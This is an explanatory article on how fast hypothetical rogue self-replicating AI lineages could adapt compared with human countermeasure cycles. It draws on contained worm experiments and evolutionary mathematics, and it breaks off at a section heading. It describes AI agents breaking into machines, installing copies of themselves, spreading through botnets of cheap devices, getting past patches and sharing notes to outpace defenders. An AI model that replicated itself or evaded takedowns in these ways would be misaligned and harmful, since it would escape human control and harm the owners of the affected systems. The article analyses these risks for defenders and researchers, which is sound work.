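# Rates of adaptation in rogue AI lineages versus human countermeasure cycles

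## What is being compared, and in what units?

A rogue AI lineage is an AI agent that runs outside anyone's control, together with all the copies descended from it. Nobody has yet reported one that sustains itself on the open internet. Researchers in AI safety and computer security study the possibility because an agent that copies itself from machine to machine would be hard to switch off, and copies that differ from one another might evolve, much as bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic. Whether people could get rid of such a lineage would depend largely on how fast it changes and how fast defenders can find the copies, understand them and deploy something that stops them. Biologists measure evolutionary change in generations, while security teams measure their work in hours and days, so comparing the two speeds requires a few definitions.

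### An agent that copies itself

The clearest example so far comes from a contained experiment. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an agent from an open-weight model and a scaffold. An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run. The scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and stored notes around the model that let it act as an agent. When the agent gained control of a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installed the model and the scaffold there, and the new copy tried to do the same to other machines. Weaker machines received only the scaffold and sent their queries to a copy that had a model. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the copies reached 20.4 machines on average, and the lines of descent ran to 5.1 generations on average and seven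 at most.

That worm was never rogue, because its makers launched it, contained it and could shut it down. METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, calls a replicating agent rogue when no human or human organisation controls it (2024 post, reproduced in part by Longterm Wiki). A rogue agent can start out in one of two ways, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes. People can release a worm on purpose, or an agent can start copying itself on its own initiative. A released worm becomes rogue in METR's sense only when its author can no longer control it, and from then on its origin matters little to the people trying to remove it. Most current agents are far from either case because, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out, a human operator supplies their computing power and can stop supplying it.

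The usual name for the abilities involved is "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term at METR, which had until then gone by the name ARC Evals. By their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of four things without help:

- make money
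- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems and improve itself
- notice that a strategy is failing and switch to another

They left out the ability to steal the weights from a developer because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful after a leak or a theft. Later papers use different definitions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication into exfiltration (the theft of the weights) and adaptation to the new environment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the narrower term "self-replication" for an agent that copies its weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines without supervision. The 2023 definition fits best for a lineage built on an open-weight model, because the weights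 don't have to be stolen.

In ARA, "adaptation" refers to what a single agent does when it drops a failing plan, whereas in evolutionary biology it refers to a change in a population over generations. A lineage could show either without the other.

### How things stand in late 2026

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested agents on twelve tasks that they considered easier than ARA itself, and the agents finished only the easiest of them. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who built the RepliBench tests, found that models succeeded at many of the component steps but posed no credible threat of self-replication. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed steps that models could not reliably complete, such as passing the identity checks that cloud providers require. Guan and colleagues' worm did not face these checks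 because it took over machines instead of renting them.

In October, two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), also reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models already managed the whole process in simplified tests. The simplifications were considerable and included removing some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers' admission: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*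 (2026) object that the tests do not show self-replication at all, because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

That last objection is partly about what counts as a copy. An agent whose scaffold and model run on different machines can still produce successors, but it stops working if somebody cuts the connection. It seems reasonable to count it as a member of the lineage, as long as we remember that a single takedown (the removal of the machines, accounts or servers that a threat runs on) may then disable many members at once.

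*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the nearest case outside the laboratory, a malicious agent that recruits other AI agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. Recruiting other agents is different from copying itself, and as of early December 2026 no public report describes a self-sustaining population in the wild.

### What a copy can inherit

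Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that their offspring inherit some of the differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. When all three conditions hold, the traits of members that leave more offspring become more common, without anyone intending it. Natural selection cannot occur if any condition is missing. A population of identical copies, for example, can grow to any size without changing.

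Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, names four things that a successor agent can inherit: model weights, code, instructions and persistent working state, which includes an agent's notes. These probably differ a great deal in how easily they vary. The weights are by far the largest file, and changing them usefully takes further training. Zhou and Freeman point out that a copy could also download its weights from a public site instead of inheriting them. If every copy did so, all would run the same model, and any heritable differences in the lineage would lie in the scaffold, the prompts and the notes, which are small. The 2026 forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that run on whatever model is available and whose whole identity consists of a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in size. An agent can rewrite that much text in a single step.

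An episode from earlier in 2026 suggests how notes can outlast the agent that wrote them. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), recounts a Reuters story about a small German-language wiki for programmers, where two researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another advice there. When the site's administrators began deleting the pages in June, agents made backup pages and left directions to them. Information passed from one agent to later ones and changed in response to removal, although there was no lineage because none of these agents was copying itself.

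Copying experiments establish that AI systems can reproduce, but not yet that they evolve. Cadotte observes that evidence of Darwinian evolution in a deployed AI population would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants.

### Generations, doublings and advantage

Generation time is the average time from the start of one copy to the start of each copy it makes. If a copy starts on Monday and the two copies it makes start on Tuesday and Thursday, the gaps are one and three days, so the generation time is two days.

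Doubling time is the time in which the number of running copies doubles, after losses. It depends on the generation time and on R, the average number of successors per copy that survive to run. If successors all start at about the same age of their parent, then

doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln R.

With a generation time of two days and R = 2, the population doubles every two days. With R = 1.2, doubling takes 7.6 days, even though each copy works just as fast. Below R = 1 the population shrinks, and at R = 0.9 it halves about every 13 days. It is therefore hard to judge growth from a short generation time without knowing the losses.

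The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional reproductive advantage of one variant over another, per generation. If ordinary copies leave 1.0 surviving successors on average and a variant leaves 1.1, then s = 0.1. The ratio of variant copies to ordinary ones grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. A variant that begins as one copy among 1,000 thus makes up half the population after ln 999 / ln(1 + s) generations, which is about 72 generations for s = 0.1 and about ten for s = 1. (A single copy may also vanish by bad luck before it gets going. The formula describes the ones that do not.)

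The coefficient s depends on the variant and its environment, so defenders change it every time they act. Cadotte likewise defines reproductive fitness as a function of both inherited traits and surroundings. A change that lets a copy get past a certain patch gives no advantage on a network without that patch, and may even be a disadvantage there.

### The defenders' clock

The other side of the comparison is the countermeasure cycle, the time defenders need to deal with a new threat. It has four stages. In detection, somebody notices a problem. In diagnosis, analysts work out what the threat is and how it gets in or stays running. Engineers then build a remedy, such as a software patch or a filter, and the owners of the affected machines deploy it. If the stages take ten, three, seven and ten days, the cycle lasts 30 days.

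The stages are worth separating because a fast one does not make up for a slow one. Guan and colleagues note that a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive worms of 2017, had been available for months before either struck. The delay was in deployment. Detection may be the weak stage against AI agents because, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the frameworks that analysts use to profile attackers assume opponents who work on human timescales. A takedown can skip a stage or two, since a hosting company can turn off a suspicious server without understanding what was on it.

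### Outgrowing removal and out-adapting remedies

People who ask whether a rogue lineage could "outpace" its defenders often run two contests together.

In one of them, copies appear faster than defenders remove them. Suppose each copy would make 1.5 successors per generation if left alone. If defenders catch a third of the successors before they can copy themselves, R, the average number of surviving successors per copy, falls to 1 and the population stays level. If they catch half, R falls to 0.75, and 1,000 copies dwindle to about three in 20 generations. If they catch a fifth, R is 1.2 and the lineage grows until it runs short of machines. None of this requires evolution, because the lineage can outgrow removal even if every copy is identical.

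A lineage can even last for a while after losing. Cadotte shows that unauthorised copies that each leave fewer than one successor can still grow in number without bound if an expanding population elsewhere keeps producing new ones. In the example with R = 0.75, a steady supply of ten new copies per generation would hold the population at about 40. Defenders who saw 40 copies month after month might conclude that the lineage was sustaining itself, when it would die out without the new supply.

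The other contest begins when a remedy stops the ordinary copies. The lineage then needs a variant that defeats the remedy, and that variant has to spread before the next remedy comes. WannaCry did very well in the first contest, hitting hundreds of thousands of systems within days, but it could not compete in the second because it carried a fixed set of attacks. Guan and colleagues note that patching the finite list of flaws used by worms of that kind has been enough to interrupt their spread. Conversely, a lineage might produce a variant that gets past every patch and still die out because hosting companies shut down its machines faster than it can find new ones.

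AI agents complicate the second contest in a way older malware did not. Guan and colleagues' worm works out a different approach for each machine it encounters, and in their tests it exploited three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended. An agent like this can get around some remedies without any inherited change. For those remedies, the spreading time is effectively zero, because every copy already has what it needs. Evolution starts to matter only when a remedy blocks every approach the existing copies can devise.

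### A common scale

Two ratios allow the speeds of the two sides to be compared. The first is the number of generations per countermeasure cycle, which is the length of the cycle divided by the generation time. The second is the time a useful variant needs to spread, divided by the length of the cycle. If the second ratio is below 1, the variant takes over before the next countermeasure arrives. If it is well above 1, defenders can act again while the variant is still rare.

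The figures below are invented for illustration. They are based on a generation time of two days and a variant that starts as one copy in 1,000. The variant counts as having spread once it makes up half the population.

| Countermeasure cycle | Generations per cycle | Spreading time ÷ cycle, s = 0.1 | Spreading time ÷ cycle, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 | 20.7 | 2.8 |
| 30 days | 15 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
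| 180 days | 90 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Fifteen generations per cycle is plenty for a variant that doubles its carrier's output to spread, but far too few for one with a 10 per cent advantage. Comparisons of software speed with committee speed tend to consider only the number of generations per cycle and leave out the strength of selection, which changes the answer about sevenfold in this table.

The second ratio is also incomplete, because it measures time only from when the variant exists and leaves out any wait for the variant to appear. It becomes uninformative when a remedy is very effective. If a patch stops every ordinary copy at once, any surviving variant immediately makes up the whole population, and the important question is whether any variant survived.

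Finally, the spreading time assumes that a useful change passes only from parent to offspring. Animal genes mostly spread that way, but text files don't have to. Any agent that opened the German wiki could read the advice on it, whoever had written it. If running copies can send one another an improved prompt or a useful note, the change spreads as fast as they exchange messages. The spreading time may then be far shorter than one generation, and this is the time that should be divided by the length of the cycle.

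## How long does a self-copying AI take to produce the next generation?

There is no rogue lineage in the wild to time, so estimates of the generation time have to come from contained experiments and arithmetic. One experiment ran long enough to give a rough figure of 24 to 33 hours on data-centre graphics processors. For cheap household devices, adding up the estimated time for each step gives a longer figure, from a few days to a month or more. Both figures could easily be several times too high or too low.

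### What happens between one copy and the next

To produce a successor, a running copy has to find a machine that could host it, gain access by breaking in or paying rent, transfer the model's weights, and start the model there. The successor's own generation begins at that point. Anything else the first copy does before then, such as earning money for its computing bills, lengthens the current generation.

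Failed attempts also lengthen the generation time. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability p and takes time t whether or not it succeeds, the stage takes t/p on average. A two-hour job that works one time in four therefore takes eight hours on average. Researchers publish success rates more often than durations, and this formula can be used to roughly estimate durations from success rates.

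The two most detailed experiments seem to differ on whether it is harder to break into a machine or to get a new copy running on it. Guan and colleagues found that their worm gained administrator access in 44 per cent of its attempts, and that 88 per cent of the machines it captured went on to run a new copy. Each new copy therefore took about 2.6 attempts (1 ÷ 0.44 ÷ 0.88), and nearly all the failures came before installation. Two-thirds of the failed break-ins happened because the agent wrote faulty code after choosing a sound approach. In Zhou and Freeman's work, the difficulty came after the break-in. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of that work, automated programs fail at getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine, with mismatched drivers, conflicting software versions and too little memory.

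These findings are compatible because each team simplified the stage that the other found hard. Guan and colleagues gave their agent ready-made tools for installing copies after it kept making syntax errors without them. Reuters reported that Zhou and Freeman removed some of the security steps. An agent that had to do everything at full difficulty would presumably fail more often and take longer than either experiment suggests.

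### From copying files to crossing borders

Early experiments tested whether an AI system could copy itself at all. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, released by Fudan University researchers in Shanghai in December 2024, reported that two systems had done so without human help. The task was modest, since the agent mostly had to set up a live instance of itself elsewhere on a file system, in about 30 steps, and did not have to find or capture a host.

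RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, covered more of the process, with 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, replicating onto new computers, and staying there for long periods. The last area matters for speed as well as survival, because a copy that needs three days to make a successor but lasts only two will leave none. But the benchmark scored the steps separately, so it shows whether an agent can do each one but gives little idea of how long the whole sequence would take.

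In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, combined the steps. According to the news site The Slop, an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on one high-end graphics processor, received a single instruction and spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The team stopped the chain after three stages, with the last copy still running. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of trials, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33 per cent. If every attempt took the same time, a Qwen lineage would need about three attempts per successor and an Opus lineage about 1.2, so the Qwen generations would be about two and a half times as long. The gap may not last, as success rates had improved sharply over the preceding year, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

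Outside experts doubted that these rates would hold up elsewhere. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Others pointed out to Live Science that the researchers had planted the flaws the agents used, that model weights are large files, and that moving them produces visible traffic. These objections imply longer generation times, because harder targets mean more failed attempts, large files take longer to send, and sending them slowly to avoid notice takes longer still.

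### One week on a test network

Of these experiments, the worm trials by Guan and colleagues come closest to measuring generation time directly. Each trial lasted 168 hours, and its longest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations, or about 33 hours per generation. Two of the 15 trials reached a seventh generation, or 24 hours per generation.

The 33-hour estimate is crude. The longest chain in a family tree tends to consist of copies that reproduced quickly, so the typical copy probably took longer. On the other hand, the 168 hours include time after the last copy in the chain had started, which inflates the estimate. The published averages don't show which error is larger.

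Guan and colleagues saw the worm's population grow roughly linearly at first and then more slowly. It would have grown exponentially if every copy had kept reproducing at the same rate. The worm infected half of the 33 machines in about five days, or 3.3 a day. At that rate the population goes from one copy to two in about seven hours but needs two and a half days to go from eight to 16, so no single doubling time describes its growth. A lone copy with the whole network open to it may therefore need much less than 33 hours. Later copies were probably slower because they were competing for a dwindling number of machines, with the difficult ones left until last.

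Several features of the test made things easier for the worm than an ordinary network would. Every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit and was reachable from every other machine, and none ran active defences. Suppose instead that only one machine in ten had a usable flaw, and that a copy spent as long on a hopeless machine as on a promising one. Gaining a host would then take ten times as long. (A sensible agent would give up sooner than that, so tenfold is on the high side.)

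The 33 hours also leave out the time a new copy on a machine with a graphics processor would need to receive the weights and start the model. Guan and colleagues skipped these steps by serving all the copies from a shared pool of processors, which let them run several trials at once. They acknowledge that this may make their times optimistic. In a separate test with processors attached to the machines, the complete installation worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

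Other circumstances suggest that future generations will be shorter. The worm ran on an unmodified 2025 model small enough for one processor, and Guan and colleagues attribute its pace to the hundreds of model calls that each target required. They expect faster hardware and more efficient models to reduce the time needed. The worm also did well against unfamiliar flaws. On the three machines with newly published flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, a higher rate than its overall average.

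### Television boxes and other cheap hosts

Data-centre processors are scarce and their owners monitor them. Zhou and Freeman wanted to know whether a lineage could survive on hardware that nobody monitors, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

In the first tests, which covered the installation stage, a model with nine billion parameters got another model of similar size running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. The hardware included a small Jetson Nano board, a Mac and a PC with a powerful graphics card, 华尔街见闻 reports. In the end-to-end trials, GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model, had to spread a model with eight billion parameters through an isolated network of eight cloud machines. The smaller model reached all eight machines in four of the five trials and seven in the other.

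GLM-5.2 was therefore installing copies of a smaller model, not of itself. This matters a good deal for generation time because a lineage needs the smaller model to install the next copy. The trials show that a strong model can install a weak one almost every time, but Zhou and Freeman say that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer still make mistakes when they put the steps together. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

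In the same experiments, the success rate for installing the model rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent when each generation passed its debugging notes to the next, according to 华尔街见闻. By the t/p rule, that increase cuts the average number of attempts from 2.2 to 1.2 and nearly halves the time spent on installation. Because copies can inherit notes that shorten their generation time, selection can act on generation time.

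To find out how slowly a model would run on the cheapest hardware, the researchers bought 15 television boxes for 55 dollars each, with four gigabytes of memory apiece. No box could hold a useful model alone, so they split a model with 26 billion parameters across all 15, setting it up by hand. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is around 18 words a minute. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) made up mostly of such boxes and cheap routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model at that speed.

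Zhou and Freeman concluded that a replicator of this kind "may be slow", with a doubling time of days. The doubling time does not determine the generation time, because a population could double every four days through four-day generations with two surviving successors per copy, or through eight-day generations with four.

The finding had a mixed reception. *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026) is cautious about it because the experiment also revealed significant obstacles to building such a replicator. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Conventional worms that replay a fixed attack spread faster than the AI version because they don't have to wait for a model, so only the network limits their speed.

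### Computing time and copying time

On the television boxes, a lineage would spend nearly all its time running the model and very little copying it. At 0.39 tokens per second, a copy writes about 34,000 tokens a day. If finding a new host, gaining access to it and getting the model to run takes 100,000 tokens of plans, commands and corrections, the copy needs about three days to write them. A compressed model with eight or nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary home connection sending 20 megabits per second can transfer in 30 minutes. A file three times that size would take an hour and a half.

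The three-day figure is probably too low. A copy spread over 15 boxes needs 15 new boxes before it has a complete successor. If each box took 100,000 tokens, a generation would last about 45 days. If the boxes are identical, each one after the first should take fewer tokens, since the copy can reuse what it has worked out. With 100,000 tokens for the first box and 5,000 for each of the others, the total is 170,000 tokens, or about five days. Zhou and Freeman's estimate of days is therefore reasonable if the lineage finds many similar devices, but much too short if it has to work out each device from scratch.

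The worm also provides a check on the assumed 100,000 tokens. Three hundred model calls of 330 tokens each would total about that, which fits the "hundreds" of calls per target that Guan and colleagues report. But a good graphics processor can generate perhaps 50 tokens a second for one agent, so 100,000 tokens would take 33 minutes. The worm took about 33 hours per generation, some sixty times as long. Failed attempts account for a factor of 2.6. The rest of the time presumably went on longer calls, reading error messages and the model's own notes, waiting for commands to finish and processors to become free, and attacking machines that the worm never managed to infect. It therefore seems quite possible that each successor requires as much work as generating a million tokens, which would take a group of television boxes a month.

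On hardware fast enough for the model to write 50 tokens a second, computing takes 33 minutes, about as long as the 30 minutes of copying. With a larger model, copying can take longer than computing. A 60-gigabyte file, which would still fit on the processors that Guan and colleagues used, takes almost seven hours to send at 20 megabits per second. Within a data centre, where connections of a gigabit per second or more are common, the same file takes eight minutes or less.

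These are all times from a copy's creation to its first successor. Copies that survive keep reproducing, so counting their later successors would make the average generation longer.

### Generations per year

The table converts these estimates into generations per year, again counting only the time to the first successor. For the television boxes and the two kinds of PC, the range assumes that each complete new copy takes between 100,000 and one million tokens to produce, and it includes the time to move the weights over a home connection. The PCs' writing speeds are also assumptions. The last row gives the rate for *E. coli* in a long-running laboratory experiment, since bacteria are the usual yardstick for fast evolution.

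| Host | Writing speed | Generation time | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 15 television boxes | 0.39 tokens/s (measured) | 3 to 30 days | 12 to 120 |
| PC without a graphics card | 5 tokens/s (assumed) | 6 hours to 2.3 days | 160 to 1,450 |
| PC with a good graphics card | 50 tokens/s (assumed) | 1 to 6 hours | 1,450 to 8,300 |
| Data-centre processors, from the trials of Guan and colleagues | not used | 24 to 33 hours | 270 to 365 |
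| Laboratory *E. coli* | none | 3.7 hours | about 2,400 |

According to the table, an AI on a PC with a graphics card would reproduce faster than a worm on data-centre processors, which is hard to believe. The PC figures are faster because they include only computing and copying time, while the worm also had to wait, fail and try again. It seems safer to treat the PC figures as the fastest pace the hardware would allow and the worm's as the pace of an actual agent on an easy network. If so, a lineage with good hardware might manage a few hundred generations a year, while laboratory *E. coli* go through seven to nine times as many as the worm did. A lineage confined to television boxes would be 20 to 200 times slower than the bacteria.

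Better models and chips will close some of this gap, though not in proportion to their speed. If the PC with a graphics card produced tokens ten times as fast, its best-case generation time would fall from a little over an hour to about 33 minutes, because moving the weights would still take half an hour. A lineage on television boxes has far more to gain, since a model that needed a tenth as many tokens to take over a host would cut its generation time from a month to three days.

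## How much faster does a larger population adapt?

The size of a lineage partly determines how much it can adapt in a year of a few hundred generations. A larger population produces useful variants more often, but each variant takes longer to spread through it, and beyond a certain size most useful variants are displaced by other useful ones. In the example worked out below, a thousandfold increase in population speeds up adaptation about sixteenfold. That figure applies to blind variation, in which changes arise at random and selection sorts them. An AI lineage whose copies share discoveries or design their own improvements could depend much less on population size.

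### How long one variant takes to spread

A selective sweep is the spread of one advantageous variant through a population. A variant that starts as a single copy among N takes about ln(N)/s generations to reach half the population when s is small. For N = 100,000 and s = 0.1, that takes about 115 generations. At roughly 33 hours per generation, based on the worm trials of Guan and colleagues, this is about 158 days.

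The time grows only with the logarithm of the population size, N, so ten times as many copies would add just 23 generations, or about a month. The strength of the advantage, s, matters far more, since doubling it halves the time.

The formula slightly overestimates how long successful variants take to spread. *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (Desai and Fisher, 2007) models a useful variant while it is still rare. The variant survives this early phase with a probability of about s, so roughly nine in ten variants with a 10 per cent advantage die out by chance. The survivors have usually had a lucky start, so they need only about ln(Ns)/s generations to take over most of the population. In the example, that is 92 generations, or 127 days.

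Both formulas assume that every copy competes with every other. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*, a 2016 review of laboratory work on bacteria that grow in layers, describes simulations in which variants could spread only to their neighbours, so they advanced as a slow wave instead of multiplying exponentially. A lineage whose copies can reach only machines on their own local networks might spread in the same way, in which case its sweeps would take longer than the formulas predict.

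### When useful variants are rare

The mutation supply is the number of new useful variants per generation. It equals N × U, where N is the population size and U is the average number of useful variants each copy produces per generation. If one copy in 100,000 produces a useful variant, a population of 1,000 has a supply of 0.01, or one useful variant every 100 generations. If s = 0.1, nine in ten of these variants vanish early, so one gets established about once in 1,000 generations.

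Desai and Fisher measure the speed of adaptation, v, as the rise in the population's average growth rate per generation. While useful variants are rare,

v = N × U × s².

The speed of adaptation is N × U × s², where N × U is the number of variants that arise, one factor of s is the chance that each survives its early phase, and the other is the improvement each brings when it takes over. Speed is proportional to N, so a population with twice as many copies adapts twice as fast. This holds as long as N × U is far below 1/ln(Ns), so that each sweep normally finishes before the next variant gets established.

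### When variants get in one another's way

In a larger population, the next useful variant appears before the previous one finishes spreading. If the two arise in separate lines of descent and copies cannot exchange changes, they cannot both take over. Biologists call this clonal interference.

Gerrish and Lenski analysed one form of competition between useful variants in 1998, and Desai and Fisher summarise the argument. Suppose that variant A has survived its early phase and begun to spread. If a better variant, B, gets established among the ordinary copies before A has taken over, B's descendants will displace A's and all the others. In a larger population, A needs longer to take over and better variants appear more often, so a variant can take over only if a better one is unlikely to get established first. The population loses more of its useful variants, but the ones it keeps are stronger.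 It still adapts faster as population size, N, increases, but less than proportionally.

Desai and Fisher object that the argument ignores any further changes in A's descendants. One of them may acquire another useful variant, D, and the combination of A and D may beat B. They argue that a population large enough for B to interfere with A is also large enough to produce such combinations routinely. Their own calculation therefore allows changes to accumulate within a line of descent. To keep the mathematics manageable, they give every useful variant the same advantage. When useful variants are common, the speed of adaptation is roughly

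v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] ÷ [ln(s/U)]².

The factor s² appears for the same reason as before. The term ln(Ns) reflects how long the copies with the most useful changes need to take over. They need longer in a larger population, so they have more time to get further ahead of the average. The term ln(s/U) reflects how long these leading copies take to produce their next useful variant. Nearly all variants arise in copies well behind the leaders, and the descendants of those copies soon die out, so adding many more average copies speeds up adaptation only a little.

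The table compares two populations with s = 0.1 and U = 1 in 100,000. These values are for illustration.

| | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful variants arising per generation | 0.01 | 10 |
| Generations between variants that get established | 1,000 | 1 |
| Generations for one variant to take over, if nothing interferes | 46 | 115 |
| Average generations per useful change gained | about 1,000 | about 61 |
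| The same at 33 hours per generation | 3.8 years | 84 days |

In the population of a million, more than 100 other variants become established in the time one would need to take over. The population gains a useful change every 61 generations. If speed had stayed proportional to N, it would gain one every generation. Increasing the population tenfold, to ten million, would shorten the interval only to 46 generations.

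Raising U works better for a small lineage. If one copy in 1,000 produced a useful variant, a population of 1,000 would gain a useful change about every 50 generations, slightly more often than the million copies in the table. A lineage that gets better at producing useful variants may therefore have less need to grow.

The calculation also assumes that each change helps regardless of which changes a copy already has. This is not always true, because some improvements require a step that is harmful by itself. *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes* (2009) simulated such cases and found that populations that adapted faster could end up less fit. Its large populations very rarely got past a point where any one change would lower their fitness.

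### How many copies could there be?

In its 2024 post on rogue replication, METR envisaged populations of thousands to millions of human-equivalents, where one human-equivalent is enough AI labour to replace one person. This forecast measures labour, whereas N in the formulas is the number of copies that can reproduce.

The number of copies, N, can differ greatly from their working capacity. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Judged by thinking speed alone, they would equal 50 million people, but N would still be one million. About 133,000 slow copies on a botnet of television boxes like Kimwolf would have the working capacity of far fewer than 133,000 people.

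Estimates for AI companies set a generous ceiling. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, calculated that OpenAI's hardware could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Their organisation, the research group Epoch AI, later used the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres to estimate the company's computing resources. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts them at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used data-centre processor. A rogue lineage that somehow obtained 1 per cent as much would have 17,000 processors. With one copy on each, as in the worm trials, N would be 17,000. (A processor can serve several copies at once, though each then runs more slowly.)

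For a lineage that has to capture or rent its machines, a range for the population size N of 1,000 to perhaps 100,000 seems easier to defend than one that extends into the millions. If U is as low as in the table, the speed of adaptation is proportional to N near the bottom of this range, but interference limits it near the top. Early growth would therefore speed up adaptation much more than later growth.

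### How often does a useful variant arise?

U is harder to estimate than N because nobody has measured it in a copying AI. It probably differs by orders of magnitude between the weights and the text that a copy inherits.

Training a model's weights takes much more memory than running the model. As a rule of thumb, ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) needs 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store the direction of each adjustment and a running record of past ones. Running a compressed model takes only about half a byte per parameter. A model with eight billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes to fine-tune, but about four to run when compressed. Zhou and Freeman's 15 television boxes had 60 gigabytes of memory in total, and fine-tuning the 26-billion-parameter model they ran would take about 416. Other methods use less memory by leaving the original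 weights unchanged and training a small add-on, and these can fit on a single good graphics card.

The calculations themselves take little time on data-centre hardware. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so training the eight-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens would require 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A data-centre processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 20 minutes.

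Editing a prompt or a script takes even less compute. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second can add a 200-token instruction in four seconds, and the television boxes could do it in under nine minutes. On weak hardware, nearly all new variation would therefore be in the text. But a quick edit may not be useful, and testing it may take far longer than writing it.

AI lineages may have almost no accidental variation. DNA copying always leaves some errors, but a computer can check a copied file against a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, and send the file again if they don't match. If every copy were checked this way, accidental changes to the weights would almost never reach the next generation. U would be close to zero for accidental variation, and a million copies would adapt through it no faster than ten copies would.

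An agent could still add random changes on purpose, and this works well for some abilities. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters. In the larger models, changes that improved performance on a particular task were common enough that random guessing was an effective way to find them. The same change often made a model worse at other tasks, so whether a change is useful depends on what a copy has to do.

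*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) followed this up with a stricter test. For each combination of a model and a behaviour, the researchers tried 300 random changes, kept the 20 that scored best, and tested those again on new examples. Among the eight models for which this search found at least one lasting improvement, it succeeded in 17 per cent of cases for behaviours that a wide range of weight settings can produce, but never in the quarter of cases with the narrowest range. No single value of U will therefore do for all purposes, because random search might find a lineage a better way to follow instructions but never a way around a particular defence.

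Testing also takes time. If each of 300 variants wrote 20,000 tokens during its trials, the total would be six million tokens. A copy writing 50 tokens a second would need 33 hours, about as long as a generation of the worm. On the television boxes, it would take almost six months. A population could divide the trials among its members, which is one way a large N would help even without selection.

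### Sharing discoveries

Clonal interference happens only when useful changes are stuck in separate lines of descent. Sexual reproduction partly solves this in animals and plants, since offspring can inherit a useful variant from each parent. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (2012) describes how this mixing, called recombination, can speed up adaptation when interference would otherwise slow it drastically.

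AI copies could go further because they can exchange notes without reproducing, so discoveries made in separate lines of descent may soon reach every copy. A useful note is also unlikely to disappear with the copy that wrote it. In the table's population of a million, ten useful variants arise per generation. With perfect sharing, all ten could be in use within a generation, whereas without sharing the population gains one every 61 generations. The speed of adaptation with perfect sharing would again be proportional to N.

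Perfect sharing is a generous assumption. With ten discoveries per generation, many would soon be duplicates, and some would conflict. Copies would also need a way to reject bad advice, which can spread as quickly as good advice. Random changes to weights are harder to combine than notes, particularly if a change that improves performance on one task reduces it on another.

Companies already coordinate agents at this scale. In September 2026 OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The agents shared intermediate findings, built on the promising ones, and reached a solution in about 88 hours. They were not a lineage, but they show that thousands of copies can pool their results within a few days.

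### Three ways to adapt

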